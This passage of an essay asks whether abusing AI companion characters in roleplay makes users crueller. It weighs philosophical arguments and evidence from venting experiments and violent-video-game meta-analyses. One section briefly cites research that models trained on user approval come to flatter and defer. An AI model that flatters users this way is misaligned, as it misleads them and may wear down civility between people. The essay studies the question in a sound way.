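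These recommendations allow both refusal and resistance, but the schema argument is a reason to prefer refusal. A Mara who argues back with wit and hurt feelings seems more like a person than one who apologises on cue, so the user might be more likely to treat real people the way he treats her. If the model stops and speaks in its own voice, it reminds him that Mara isn't real. But a convincing Mara could also teach him that people mind being bullied. Finding out which effect is larger would require an experiment.

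### Habits formed with obliging machines

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* treats tolerance of abuse as one of several related features. Some companions are unconditionally amiable, so they never feel anger or contempt toward the user. They also tolerate subordination that few people would accept, since the user can end the relationship at will, edit their memories or return them to an earlier state. Users may get used to this and become less able to cope with friction or negotiate with an equal. People already tend to be harsher online than face to face, and knowing that a companion isn't human may reduce their restraint further.

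The paper proposes a series of consequences as a remedy. A companion might impose a short timeout after an abusive exchange and then stay noticeably less engaged until the user makes some effort to repair the relationship. This is a fairly demanding form of resistance. It could fail because users may roll a companion back to an earlier state to escape a conflict, a problem the paper raises in another context. If Mara walks out and the user can restore her with one click, her leaving has very little consequence for him.

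*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* presents its causal claims as hypotheses for others to test. The paper counts a companion as harmful if it leaves the user worse off than a more responsibly designed one would have, even if he is better off than with no companion. To answer the paper, a defender of compliant characters would therefore have to show both that they do users no harm compared with having no app and that a character with some self-respect wouldn't be better for users.

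Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss something milder than abuse in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*. They use the term "norm leakage" for communication habits that carry over from AI to people. For example, a user finds that a blunt command works as well as a polite request, so he stops being polite. Companies also train models partly on what users like, which encourages the models to flatter and defer. Someone who gets used to a capable partner that seldom objects or asks him to justify himself may start to find it irritating when people do.

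Gu and colleagues compare this to how people who recycle at work become more likely to recycle at home. One explanation for such spillover is that people like to be consistent, and another is that they infer what sort of person they are from what they do. The second fits roleplay less well, because the user can attribute his cruelty to the part he was playing. But spillover is more likely between situations that seem alike, and a row with Mara about the state of the flat is much more like home life than a curt request to fix a spreadsheet.

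If they are right, heavy users of deferential systems should become more demanding and less patient with people than equally heavy users of less deferential systems. The change could matter even if nobody becomes violent. A man who would never hit his wife might still come to expect her to apologise first. Some short experiments have found small carry-over effects after conversations with AI, but Gu and colleagues say nobody knows how long these last or whether differently designed systems would prevent them.

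They recommend that models respond to demeaning prompts with calm assertiveness, keep a respectful tone without flattery, and refuse "demeaning frames". An assistant can do this fairly easily, for example by fixing the user's spreadsheet without agreeing that it is an idiot. But in a roleplay, the demeaning frame may be the premise of the story. If the user describes Mara as a worthless wife who deserves what she gets, a model could refuse that frame by declining the story or by playing Mara as a woman who doesn't accept the description.

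Most of their advice is compatible with Mara standing up for herself. But they want systems to make the boundary between human and machine explicit, which a character can hardly do without leaving the story. They also want models to state the norm when a request is uncivil, which is close to the lecturing that Lima and Morisseau expect to make users behave worse.

### Arguments from character

All of these arguments would fail if abusive roleplay had no effect on how people treat each other. Some arguments about the user's character also depend on such an effect, although they are often thought not to.

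Immanuel Kant held that we owe animals nothing directly, because they lack reason, yet he condemned cruelty to them. In his lectures on ethics, he said that a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work does the dog no wrong but damages the humanity in himself. Someone who is cruel to animals, Kant thought, becomes hard in his dealings with people. The same reasoning could apply to Mara without assuming that she feels anything. (If models can be harmed after all, there is a more direct objection to abusing them.)

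This is partly a prediction, and evidence could count against it. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant calls avoiding cruelty to animals a duty to oneself, but his reason is still that such cruelty dulls the sympathy that helps a person treat others well. The comparison between Mara and the dog is also imperfect. The dog suffers, so its owner has to override his sympathy to hurt it. A user who is sure that Mara feels nothing may have much less sympathy to override.

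Kate Darling, who studies robot ethics at MIT, has some evidence that people feel sympathy for machines. In a 2013 workshop, she and a colleague let people play with small robotic dinosaurs and then told them to destroy the toys. The participants refused. One took a hatchet to a dinosaur only after the organisers threatened to destroy all of them otherwise. Darling had already used Kant's argument in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), where she suggested that societies might protect lifelike robots from abuse much as they protect animals. Her case depends largely on the chance that cruelty to robots makes people more callous. If it does, companies have a reason to decline abusive scenes, or at least not to build characters that invite them.

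The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Virtue and Vice in Our Relationships with Robots* (2021) that vicious behaviour toward a robot can reveal a real vice, even if the person never treats anyone else worse because of it. On this view, a man who spends his evenings enjoying a simulated woman's humiliation has something wrong with him, however considerate he is at work. A study that found no carry-over to how people treat each other therefore wouldn't refute Sparrow. He doesn't think that kindness to a robot shows virtue in the same way, because virtue requires seeing a situation correctly and a robot has no feelings to be kind to.

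Sparrow's view also complicates the case for characters that resist. In the earlier *Robots, Rape, and Representation* (2017), he argued that it would be unethical to build a sex robot that can refuse consent so that users can act out rape, but that a robot unable to refuse may also be objectionable because of what it represents about women. Similarly, a user who wants to break someone's will can act that out with a Mara who fights back and loses, and he may enjoy this more than immediate submission. If the model doesn't decline the scene, her resistance has to succeed. She could, for instance, leave and not return to the story.

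Other philosophers deny that enjoying a fictional wrong must express a vice. Brandon Cooke argues in *Ethics and Fictive Imagining* (2014) that even if taking pleasure in real cruelty is wrong, it doesn't follow that taking pleasure in cruelty imagined as part of a fiction is wrong. The user may be enjoying the drama, the skill of playing a monster well, or a feeling of power that he likes only because nobody is hurt. He might be horrified to overhear a neighbour saying the same words to a real person. It is also not obvious why enjoying Mara's humiliation would show a vice if enjoying a well-written murder doesn't.

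Sparrow's defenders can reply that it depends on what the man enjoys. If he has modelled Mara on the woman who left him, and he enjoys the scene less when she has another woman's name, his pleasure isn't only in the fiction. This seems right, but it makes the argument hard to turn into a rule for a model. A man with a grievance and a man who likes playing villains could type the same lines, and the model would often see only those lines.

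## Whether acting out anger reduces it

Psychologists have tested catharsis theory since the 1950s, mostly by insulting volunteers, giving some of them an outlet, and then letting everyone do something mildly unpleasant to another person. The outlets have included hammers, punching bags and dolls, so the experiments apply to AI characters only by analogy. The analogy is much closer for some users than for others.

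### The early experiments

An early experiment that favoured catharsis used an outlet closer to roleplay than hitting a punching bag is. In 1955 Feshbach insulted a group of students, gave some of them a fantasy activity and others a non-fantasy task, and then measured their aggressive drive. The results fitted the idea that expressing aggression in fantasy uses up some of the drive. But someone with a weaker drive may still treat the next person just as badly. An absorbing fantasy can also distract a student from an insult, which would reduce anger without releasing aggression.

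Later results contradicted catharsis theory, which predicts that acting out anger reduces it. In a 1959 experiment that Bushman describes in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), Hornberger had an accomplice insult the participants. Half of them then hammered nails for ten minutes. When everyone got a chance to criticise the accomplice, the people who had hammered nails were more hostile than those who hadn't. The experiment is weak evidence by itself, because Hornberger's report takes up only one page of *American Psychologist* and ten minutes of hammering might itself have irritated people.

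By 1973 Albert Bandura was calling for a moratorium on catharsis theory and on venting in therapy. In 1977 Geen and Quanty reviewed the experiments and concluded that venting does not reduce aggression and, if anything, increases it. They found that venting can calm the body, but only when people attack the person who provoked them and believe that person won't retaliate. Attacking a substitute did not lower arousal.

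An AI character meets only one of these conditions, which is that it can't retaliate in any way that matters. It is still a substitute for the person who angered the user, even if the user has given it his manager's name. On Geen and Quanty's account, then, abusing the character should not calm him physically, let alone make him kinder.

### Punching bags

These doubts had little effect on popular advice. Bushman quotes a 1993 self-help book that tells angry readers to picture a particular person's face on a pillow or punching bag and hit it. He also found a catalogue advertisement for Wham-It, a 42-inch toy with a clear pocket for a photograph of the person the buyer wanted to hit. A chatbot modelled on a former partner has a similar appeal because it also stands in for a particular person.

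In 1999 Bushman, Roy Baumeister and Angela Stack published two experiments on the effects of telling people that venting reduces anger. According to the press release *Despite Popular Myth That "Venting" Reduces Anger, There Is No Scientific Basis*, 360 undergraduates in the first experiment read a fake newspaper article that either recommended venting or debunked it, and the researchers angered half of each group. The angry students who had read the recommendation were the most eager to hit a punching bag.

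The second experiment used 700 other students. Each wrote a short essay on abortion and got it back with scathing comments, supposedly from an unseen partner. Some then hit a punching bag for two minutes. Afterward, each student played a reaction-time game against either the partner who had insulted them or one who had not. They chose how loud and long a blast of noise their opponent would hear after losing. Colburn (1999) reported in *"Blowing Off Steam" May Not Reduce Anger* that the students who had hit the bag were more likely to give loud, long blasts. This was true even of students whom the researchers had persuaded to believe in catharsis.

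Students who read the article in favour of venting and then hit the bag were also more aggressive than those who read the article against it. That comparison is harder to interpret, because an article that recommends aggression might encourage people to retaliate whether or not they punch anything.

Still, the experiments give companies a reason to be careful about what they promise. Eugenia Kuyda's suggestion that Replika users may need somewhere to take out their anger is close to the message of the fake article. If users believe it, angry people may seek out abusive scenes and come away no calmer. Bushman and Jodi Whitaker suspected that the same belief helps explain the popularity of violent video games, and the Association for Psychological Science's *The ignorant and the furious* describes their experiment testing this. The belief would also create a selection effect, since people who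 were already angry would choose the violent material.

Bushman's 2002 experiment is the most useful for judging abusive roleplay because he varied what people thought about while they punched. He angered 300 men and 300 women with the same trick, which included a handwritten note that their essay was among the worst the reader had seen. He then randomly assigned 200 students to each of three groups. One group hit a 70-pound punching bag while looking at a photograph of the student they thought had written the note, and were told to think about that person. Another hit the bag while looking at a photograph of someone exercising and thought about getting fit. The control group sat quietly for two minutes, supposedly while the experimenter fixed a computer.

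The students rated their anger on 15 adjectives. In the reaction-time game, they could then blast noise of up to 105 decibels at the person who had insulted them. Bushman combined the loudness and length of the blasts into one score, where zero was roughly the average for all 600 students.

| | Sat quietly | Punched, thinking of fitness | Punched, thinking of the insulter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (15 to 75) | 26.3 | 27.3 | 29.8 |
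| Aggression score | −0.21 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Average number of punches | none | 127.5 | 112.2 |

The students who thought about the insulter while punching were angrier (*d* = 0.31) and more aggressive (*d* = 0.30) than the control group, who sat still. These effects are small to moderate. A *d* of 0.30 means that about 62% of the students in the first group were more aggressive than the average student in the control group. One man in the first group became so angry that he punched a hole in the laboratory wall. Punching did not cheer people up either, since positive mood was almost the same in all three groups.

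The fitness group's aggression fell between that of the other two groups, and Bushman couldn't reliably distinguish it from either. It differed from the control group's by a *d* of about 0.17, and Bushman calculated that he would have needed 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even an effect of 0.2. So punching may slightly increase aggression even in someone who is thinking about something else, or it may have no effect.

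The experiment also had no group that thought about the insulter without punching, so the thinking alone could have caused the extra anger. This matters because a user in a roleplay types and doesn't hit anything. Typed abuse might be harmless if the punching caused the anger, but a long scene about someone the user hates could be just as bad as hitting the punching bag if the thinking did.

### Why venting might backfire

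The best-supported explanation of Bushman's result is rumination, which means dwelling on a bad mood and its causes. Anger generally fades within about ten minutes if people don't ruminate. According to Leonard Berkowitz's cognitive neoassociation theory, memory links aggressive thoughts to angry feelings and to urges to attack, so any one of them can revive the others. Someone who hits a bag while looking at a picture of his enemy keeps all three active when they would otherwise die down.

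People can ruminate without hitting anything. In *Chewing on It Can Chew You Up* (2005), Bushman, Bonacci and colleagues gave 42 students four minutes to solve hard anagrams while loud Stravinsky played. The experimenter then told them irritably that they had done so badly that repeating the test would waste his time. For the next 25 minutes, some students wrote about topics such as "why people treat you the way they do". Others wrote about neutral topics, such as the layout of the local post office, or about happy memories.

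The students then watched a video of a research assistant asking trivia questions. The assistant was competent in one version, but in the other read too fast, muddled the answers and called Leonardo da Vinci "Leon Divinsky". Afterward, the students rated the assistant, who they believed was applying for a paid job, so a harsh rating could hurt the assistant's chances. Students who had ruminated rated the clumsy assistant more harshly than students who had written about neutral topics.

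With 42 students divided among six conditions, the experiment was far too small to estimate the size of the effect. But Bushman and colleagues found the same pattern in two further experiments, one of which had people ruminate for eight hours. The victim is also more relevant to abuse at home than the one in the punching bag experiment, because the assistant had nothing to do with the anagrams and had only been a little annoying. Similarly, a man might spend half an hour telling a character what he thinks of his manager, then find that his girlfriend has forgotten to pay a bill and shout at her, when on another day he would have reacted far less severely.

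Physical arousal is another possible explanation, but it does not fit Bushman's results well. Arousal tends to strengthen whatever a person is already inclined to do, which for an insulted person may be to retaliate. The students who thought about fitness threw more punches than those who thought about the insulter, so if arousal were the cause, they should have been the most aggressive. If anything, they were less aggressive than the students who thought about the insulter. Arousal from exertion is even less relevant to someone typing on a sofa, though an exciting scene could also raise his heart rate.

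Relief could also make people more aggressive by rewarding aggression. If a man feels better each time he belittles someone, he may learn to do it whenever he feels bad. Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips tested part of this idea in *Do People Aggress to Improve Their Mood?* (2001). They persuaded some participants that venting works, and these people responded more aggressively to an insulting criticism than a control group did. The difference disappeared when participants believed they had taken a pill that would temporarily freeze their mood, which suggests that those who believed in venting had retaliated to feel better.

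This evidence is about what people expect from aggression, and their expectations may be wrong. Even a wrong expectation could sustain a habit. If it does, a user's sincere report that bullying Mara makes him feel better should not reassure us, because the relief would bring him back to bullying.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Kjærvik and Bushman (2024), in *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. They divided the activities into those that lower physiological arousal (meditation, yoga and slow breathing) and those that raise it (jogging, cycling, martial arts and hitting a bag). The outcomes were anger, aggression and hostility, which here means a generally negative view of other people. A negative *g* means the activity reduced them.

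Activities that lower arousal reduced anger (*g* = −0.63, 95% CI −0.82 to −0.43), while activities that raise arousal had little or no effect on average (*g* = −0.02, 95% CI −0.13 to 0.09). Kjærvik and Bushman conclude that angry people should calm down rather than let off steam.

The second estimate suggests that vigorous activity generally does little to get rid of anger, which counts against the view that acting out anger relieves it. It doesn't show that such activity does harm, so it is also consistent with the view that abusive roleplay is only a story. The evidence that venting makes matters worse comes from individual experiments such as Bushman's.

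The result for arousal-raising activities is also mostly about exercise. Of the 146 effect sizes in that group, 22 came from aerobics, 17 from jogging, 15 from weight training and 13 from school physical education. Only seven came from punching or kicking an object. Their average was −0.13, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.03, which if anything suggests a slight reduction in anger, although Kjærvik and Bushman warn against reading much into so few effect sizes. The broader class of aggressive activities, which includes kickboxing, paintball and rage rooms, averaged −0.03 across 31 effect sizes. None of these categories isolates attacks on a stand-in for a particular person, the kind of venting that did worst in Bushman's experiment.

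Most participants weren't angry to begin with, either, so much of the data hardly tests catharsis theory, which is about releasing anger people already have. Only 23 of the 146 effect sizes came from people whom the researchers had provoked. Those averaged −0.07, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.20, which is wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm.

Individual effects varied widely around the average of −0.02, from −2.20 to 3.10, so the average is not a reliable guide to the effect of any particular activity. Jogging made people angrier on average (*g* = 0.71), while ball sports made them less angry (*g* = −0.36), perhaps because games are fun. Laboratory studies leaned toward harm (*g* = 0.26, with an interval that just included zero), while studies in schools and other everyday settings found a small benefit (*g* = −0.17). Kjærvik and Bushman also found considerable signs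 of publication bias and outliers among the arousal-raising studies.

Another weakness is that 138 of the effect sizes in the arousal-raising studies were based on participants' self-reports, and only two on researchers' observations of behaviour. A person's report that he seldom threatens people may be accurate, but his wife might report otherwise.

The evidence for calming down has similar problems. Calming activities had an effect of −0.68 when people rated themselves, but a statistically insignificant −0.10 when somebody else rated them. Among people researchers had deliberately provoked, the effect was −0.22, with an interval that just reached zero. The evidence for calming down is still better than the evidence for venting. But when a model answers a furious user with a breathing exercise, the effect is likely to be smaller than the full −0.63.

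The modern evidence against catharsis comes from fewer independent sources than the number of papers suggests. Bushman wrote or co-wrote the 1999, 2001, 2002 and 2005 experiments and the meta-analysis, and he helped develop the general aggression model, which predicts that venting will fail. This is no reason to dismiss the results, and Hornberger, Geen and Quanty reached similar conclusions before he did.

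### Feeling better and behaving better

Some researchers have found that retaliation does bring relief. In 2008 Verona and Sullivan reported that people's heart rates fell after they retaliated against an opponent in a laboratory game. Chester and DeWall have argued that rejected people become aggressive partly to repair their mood. GoodTherapy's *The Cathartic Effect of Aggression* cites two studies by Bresin and Gordon as evidence that not all aggression is bad.

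None of this contradicts the punching bag experiments, because a person can feel better after venting without behaving any better. If a man's heart slows after he insults someone, we can't tell from that whether he is less likely to insult the next person, because he is calm, or more likely to, because insulting someone calmed him.

The best-known recent experiments supporting symbolic revenge used a voodoo doll. In *Righting a wrong* (2018), Liang, Brown and colleagues asked people to recall a time when a supervisor had abused them. Some then went to a website and labelled a picture of a doll with the supervisor's initials. They had one minute to attack it with pins, pliers and fire, according to Improbable Research's *Retaliation on a voodoo doll (symbolizing an abusive supervisor) restores justice* (2018). One experiment used 195 full-time employees in the United States and Canada, who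 were each paid a dollar. The other used 150 business students, according to SHRM, an association for human resources managers.

People who harmed a digital doll representing a real person who had wronged them recovered some of their sense of justice. Of the experiments, this is probably the closest to abusive roleplay on a screen, because the attack was symbolic and nobody got hurt. A man who bases a character on his manager and then humiliates it is doing much the same thing at greater length.

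But the data that Liang and colleagues published with the paper show that they counted how many words related to injustice people produced in a word-completion task, rather than measuring anger or aggression. The idea is that someone who still feels wronged will think of such words more easily. This measures a feeling only indirectly, and the researchers did not test how participants treated their supervisors, colleagues or families afterwards. In the student experiment, 30 people who were supposed to attack the doll didn't, which makes the comparison less reliable.

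Liang, Coulombe and colleagues argue in a related paper, *Can Two Wrongs Make a Right?*, that retaliation can also protect the well-being of people with abusive supervisors. If so, that is a real benefit, because someone who can't confront a cruel manager without losing his job has few ways to get even, and a minute with a doll harms nobody. In *Bully Bosses and the Coping Power of Voodoo*, Tepper (2018) accepts that the doll may bring immediate relief, but he won't recommend it until somebody shows that it works better in the long run than alternatives such as forgiving the supervisor or learning from the experience.

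Two Japanese experiments suggest that people can relieve anger without attacking anything. In *Anger is eliminated with the disposal of a paper*, Kanaya and Kawai (2024) insulted participants about an essay, then gave them three minutes to write down what had made them angry and why. In the first experiment (50 students in the final analysis), half threw the page into a bin and half kept it in a folder on the desk. In the second (46 people), half shredded the page and half put it in a clear box.

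In the first experiment, average anger on a scale from 1 to 6 rose from 1.59 to 3.34 among the students who would later throw the page away, and fell to 1.87 after they did. Among those who kept it, anger rose from 1.78 to 3.45 and fell only to 2.64. The second experiment produced almost the same pattern. Kanaya and Kawai think that people come to identify their anger with the page and feel rid of the anger when they destroy the page.

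The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Kanaya and Kawai also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. They treated a factor above 3 as support for an effect and anything between 0.33 and 3 as inconclusive. The crucial question was whether anger changed differently in the two groups, and the factors for it were 1.17 and 1.62, both inconclusive. They also measured only what people said they felt, and general negative mood did not differ reliably between the groups.

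Even if the effect is real, it offers little support for abusing a character. The researchers told participants to analyse why they were angry, and earlier studies had found that people who relive a provocation emotionally tend to stay angry or get angrier. Ranting at a character that plays one's manager sounds more like reliving the provocation. The nearest equivalent in an app would be writing an account of what happened, reading it over and deleting it. Kanaya and Kawai suggest trying their method on phones, but they tested it only on paper.

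The students who kept the page also calmed down considerably. If anger usually fades within minutes, almost anyone who vents for fifteen minutes will feel calmer afterward and may wrongly credit the venting. Anecdotes about venting can't rule out this mistake because they have no comparison group. In Bushman's experiment, the comparison group sat doing nothing and ended up less angry than the people who had hit a punching bag while thinking about the student in the photograph.

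### Which roleplay these experiments resemble

The experiments apply most closely to a user who is angry with a real person and attacks a character that represents them. A man who has just been humiliated by his manager and spends the evening degrading a character with the manager's name closely resembles the students who punched the bag while looking at a photograph. The best guess from these experiments is that he will be somewhat angrier afterwards than if he had done something else, and slightly more aggressive if someone provokes him. He may still feel that he has taken revenge.

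Even Bushman's experiment doesn't match roleplay exactly. A character might apologise or argue, unlike a punching bag. The roleplayer has also sought out his scene, while hitting the bag was the first choice of only 6% of the men and 1% of the women among Bushman's students. And if the man uses the scene to work out what he should have told his manager, this is closer to the analytical writing in the Japanese experiments than to punching a photograph.

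The effect is harder to predict when the same man takes his anger out on Mara, who has nothing to do with his work. If he thinks about his manager throughout, the research on rumination suggests that he will stay angry. If the story takes his mind off work, it may help, because distraction tends to reduce anger. But a story about a heist would presumably distract him just as well, so the benefit would not support the idea that he needs to abuse someone.

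The experiments are a poor guide to a user who isn't angry and enjoys the fantasy. He has no grievance to dwell on, so the main explanation for why venting backfires doesn't apply to him. Catharsis doesn't apply either, unless aggression builds up without provocation, as Lorenz believed.

We also can't learn much about habits from these experiments. Most of them tested people within an hour or so of a single provocation, whereas the rehearsal argument is about someone who repeats similar scenes for months. Violent video games are a better comparison for both the calm user and the habitual one, because many players start a game in a good mood and return to it for years.

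## Whether violent games make players more aggressive

Violent video games are the best available comparison for someone who bullies Mara night after night, because psychologists have studied them more than any other pastime of this kind. In *Grand Theft Auto V*, a player can knock down a pedestrian with a stolen car, beat up a passer-by, and do both again a minute later. He carries out the violence himself, the characters scream, run or shoot back, and he may keep playing for hundreds of hours.

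The competing views of roleplay also apply to violent games. If the games provide catharsis, regular play should make players less aggressive. If they serve as rehearsal, it should make players more aggressive, and if players treat them as fiction, it should hardly change them.

After about four decades of research, psychologists still haven't agreed on which of these happens. Children and Screens' *Video Gaming and Youth Research at a Glance* (2026) calls the evidence on violent games and aggressive behaviour mixed. The broadest recent overview, the World Health Organization-funded *Video Games and Health* (Griffioen, Van Rooij and colleagues, 2026), covers 443 reviews and meta-analyses published between 2010 and 2025. It maps the questions researchers have asked but doesn't pool their results, so it gives no new estimate for aggression. Griffioen and colleagues found that few studies follow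 the same people over time, and that researchers have paid little attention to whether effects grow with the amount of play. Studies of these kinds would be the most useful for judging how a year of abusive roleplay affects someone.

The main pooled estimates therefore date from 2010 to 2020, and newer papers mostly argue about the studies behind them.

### The pooled estimates

The earliest of the four main meta-analyses is *Violent Video Game Effects on Aggression, Empathy, and Prosocial Behavior* (Anderson and colleagues, 2010). *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* (Ferguson, 2015) covers only children and adolescents. The other two are *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression Over Time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) and *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships ...?* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020). Both include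 only longitudinal studies, which measure the same people at least twice.

| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 136 papers with about 130,000 participants | Aggressive behaviour | *r* = 0.19 |
| Ferguson | 101 studies of children and adolescents | Aggression | *r* = 0.06 |
| Prescott and colleagues | 24 longitudinal studies with over 17,000 participants | Physical aggression | β = 0.106, or 0.078 with more controls |
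| Drummond and colleagues | 28 longitudinal samples with about 21,000 participants | Aggressive or violent behaviour | *r* = 0.059 |

The highest figure combines several kinds of study. In a typical experiment, students play a violent or non-violent game for perhaps 15 minutes and then get a chance to act aggressively towards someone, often with the same noise blasts that Bushman used in his punching bag research. Such an experiment rules out selection but doesn't measure the effects of habitual play. Anderson and colleagues also included surveys that measured people's gaming and aggression at the same time, which can't rule out selection.

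Longitudinal studies deal with selection better. Prescott and colleagues pooled studies that lasted from three months to four years, with participants whose average age ranged from 9 to 19. They found a standardised regression coefficient (β) of 0.106. This means that if two teenagers begin equally aggressive and one plays more violent games by one standard deviation, that teenager will on average be about a tenth of a standard deviation more aggressive later. The coefficient fell to 0.078 when Prescott and colleagues also controlled for all the other background factors that the studies had recorded.

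Drummond and colleagues modelled their selection rules on Prescott's but added newer studies and some Prescott had left out. They estimated an effect of 0.059 (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.084). For the ten samples that scored highest on their list of good research practices, the estimate was 0.012 (−0.010 to 0.034). But researchers dispute what counts as good practice, and Anderson and colleagues had found a larger effect in the studies they considered best.

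The two longitudinal meta-analyses report similar main figures but draw different conclusions. Prescott's team interprets its figure of about 0.08 as a small but real effect of games on physical aggression. Drummond's team thinks its figure of about 0.06 is so small that flawed methods could have produced it, and decided before the analysis to treat anything under 0.10 as too small to matter in practice.

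According to the rehearsal argument, effects build up with practice. Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in longer studies, and they take this as evidence against accumulation. The test is weak because a study's length is the time between its surveys, and a boy surveyed again after four years may have given up violent games after one. A better test would compare people who had played for 50, 500 and 5,000 hours.

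None of the four meta-analyses finds that playing violent games lowers aggression on average. Even the low end of Drummond's interval for the better studies, an *r* of −0.010, would be a reduction of only about 0.02 standard deviations. This counts against defending abusive roleplay as catharsis, since violent games give players far more chance to act out aggression than two minutes of punching a bag. Some players believe the games calm them. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects ...?* suggests that they notice their mood improve and mistake this for a drop in aggression. The same mistake could easily explain why a user feels that an evening of bullying Mara has done him good.

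The averages fit the argument from fiction better, but they don't settle it. An effect of 0.012 is negligible for most purposes, unlike one of 0.19.

### What the estimates would mean if games caused the aggression

Suppose half of a large group of young men play violent games, and the two halves would otherwise be alike. Suppose also that their scores on a scale of aggression follow a normal curve with the same spread in each half, that games affect every player in the same way, and that play causes the whole correlation. Men who score more than two standard deviations above the non-players' average might be the ones who get into fights often enough to worry their families. About 2.3% of non-players score that high.

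An *r* of 0.06 converts to a *d* of 0.12, which means the players' average is 0.12 standard deviations higher. The line is then 1.88 standard deviations above their average, and about 3.0% of players are over it. An *r* of 0.19 converts to a *d* of 0.39, which puts about 5.3% of players over the line.

Among 1,000 players, the smaller estimate implies about 7 extra very aggressive men, on top of the 23 there would have been anyway. The larger estimate implies about 30 extra, and Drummond's estimate for the better studies, 0.012, implies one or two.

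This helps explain how people can draw opposite conclusions from the same small correlation. With an *r* of 0.06, the average player would change too little for his friends to notice, and games would account for less than half of one percent of the variation in aggression. But the same effect would raise the number of very aggressive men by about a third, which would mean many more fights if tens of millions of people play.

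The percentages above the line depend heavily on the assumptions, especially the assumption that games cause aggression. If the correlation exists because more aggressive people choose violent games, then games push nobody over the line. Aggression scores also seldom follow a normal curve, since most people report very little aggression and a few report a lot, so the percentages are only illustrations.

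The effect may also be uneven. If nine players in ten didn't change and the tenth became more aggressive by 1.2 standard deviations, the average shift would still be 0.12, but about 4.2% of players would be above the line, instead of the 3.0% expected if everyone shifted equally. Nobody has shown that games work like this, though Children and Screens mentions research in which young people with certain "risk profiles" were more likely to be aggressive. An average close to zero is more reassuring about the typical user of a roleplay app than about the few who have a history of violence.

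### Two months of *Grand Theft Auto*

Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, ran the trial that comes closest to testing habitual play. They randomly assigned 90 adults who had played few or no video games in the previous six months to play *Grand Theft Auto V*, play *The Sims 3*, or play nothing. The two gaming groups had to play for at least half an hour a day for two months. *Is playing violent video games a risk factor for aggressive behaviour?* describes *Grand Theft Auto V* as the story of three criminals, with intense violence and strong language, and *The Sims 3* as a game in which the player runs the daily lives of simulated people.

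Before and after the two months, everyone took a long series of tests of aggression, empathy, sexist attitudes, impulsivity and mental health. Kühn and colleagues found no meaningful change in the *Grand Theft Auto* players compared with either of the other groups, and none in a follow-up two months later. Only three of their 208 comparisons were statistically significant at the usual threshold, fewer than the roughly ten expected by chance.

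The trial is valuable because it rules out selection and lasted far longer than a laboratory session. It also measured sexist attitudes, which is useful because *Grand Theft Auto* is notorious for its treatment of women and much of the worry about characters like Mara is about how men will treat their partners.

But the trial had only about 30 people in each of its three groups. With groups that small, a result of exactly zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.5 in *d*, although adjusting for people's earlier scores narrows this somewhat. That range includes the *d* of about 0.39 that Anderson and colleagues reported. The trial makes it unlikely that two months of violent play turns ordinary adults into noticeably aggressive ones, but it is weak evidence about subtler effects. It also recruited people who didn't normally play, and people who seek out violence might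 react differently from those asked to try it by a researcher.

### Studies of people who already play

PsyPost's *Playing violent video games does not appear to have a meaningful impact on aggression* reports the criticism that most other studies don't measure play directly. Researchers usually ask people what they play and for how long, and people remember badly. Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2022) instead used game companies' records for 2,580 players of two online shooters, *Apex Legends* and *Outriders*, over six weeks. They compared the hours each person had played with how aggressive that person later reported feeling, and found virtually no relationship.

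That result is more precise than Kühn's because it comes from so many players and accurate records. But it concerns feelings, and as with venting, a person can feel no angrier and still treat people worse. The players also chose how many hours they played, rather than being assigned them.

Relying on teenagers' own reports creates another problem. A boy who is frank about playing violent games may also be frank about hitting his brother, so frankness alone can make the two answers correlate. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, asked 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 about the games they had recently played, and asked a parent or other carer of each teenager about the teenager's aggressive behaviour over the past month. They used official European and American age ratings to measure how violent the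 games were. They also registered their analysis in advance, which kept them from trying several methods and choosing which to report based on the results.

The researchers found no link between violent play and aggression. They also found no sign of a curved relationship, such as moderate players being the least aggressive.

This is one of the better surveys because it asked carers, though they don't see what happens at school and may not hear about it. Its size is also a limitation, because a survey of 1,004 people has only about an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.06. Its failure to find a correlation is therefore quite compatible with the estimates from Ferguson and from Drummond's team, but harder to reconcile with a correlation of 0.19.

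*The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalysed the survey's data with a more detailed score for violent content and different statistical controls and, unlike the original analysis, reported that players of violent games were more aggressive. Even an undisputed link in a single survey might arise because more aggressive people choose violent games.

A Czech study surveyed adolescents every six months for two years, starting at age 11. It tested whether children who played more violent games than usual for them became more aggressive than usual for them six months later. Comparing each child with themselves removes the influence of lasting traits such as temperament, which reduces the problem of selection. The original 2024 analysis found little support for the general aggression model.

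Teng and Bushman have since reanalysed these data and objected to that conclusion. The original researchers replied in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (Lacko, Machackova and Smahel, 2026), where they repeated the analysis with several ways of scoring how violent each child's games were. No version consistently showed that violent games made the children more aggressive or less empathetic. Some scoring methods showed children becoming less aggressive after playing more violent games than usual.

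That last finding is the closest thing to evidence for catharsis in these studies, but it appeared with only some scoring methods. Defending abusive roleplay on that basis would require replicating the finding in a new sample, preferably of adults.

### Games and violent crime

Noise blasts and questionnaire answers are very different from assault. In 2015, the American Psychological Association linked violent games to aggression but not to violent crime, according to *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force on Violent Media*. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* reports that the association's task force had too little evidence to establish a connection to crime. The association didn't conclude that games have no effect on crime.

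Economists have looked for evidence in game release dates. When a popular game comes out, many people start playing it within the same few weeks, mostly for reasons unrelated to how violent they feel. If violent games quickly made people dangerous, assaults should rise after a popular one is released.

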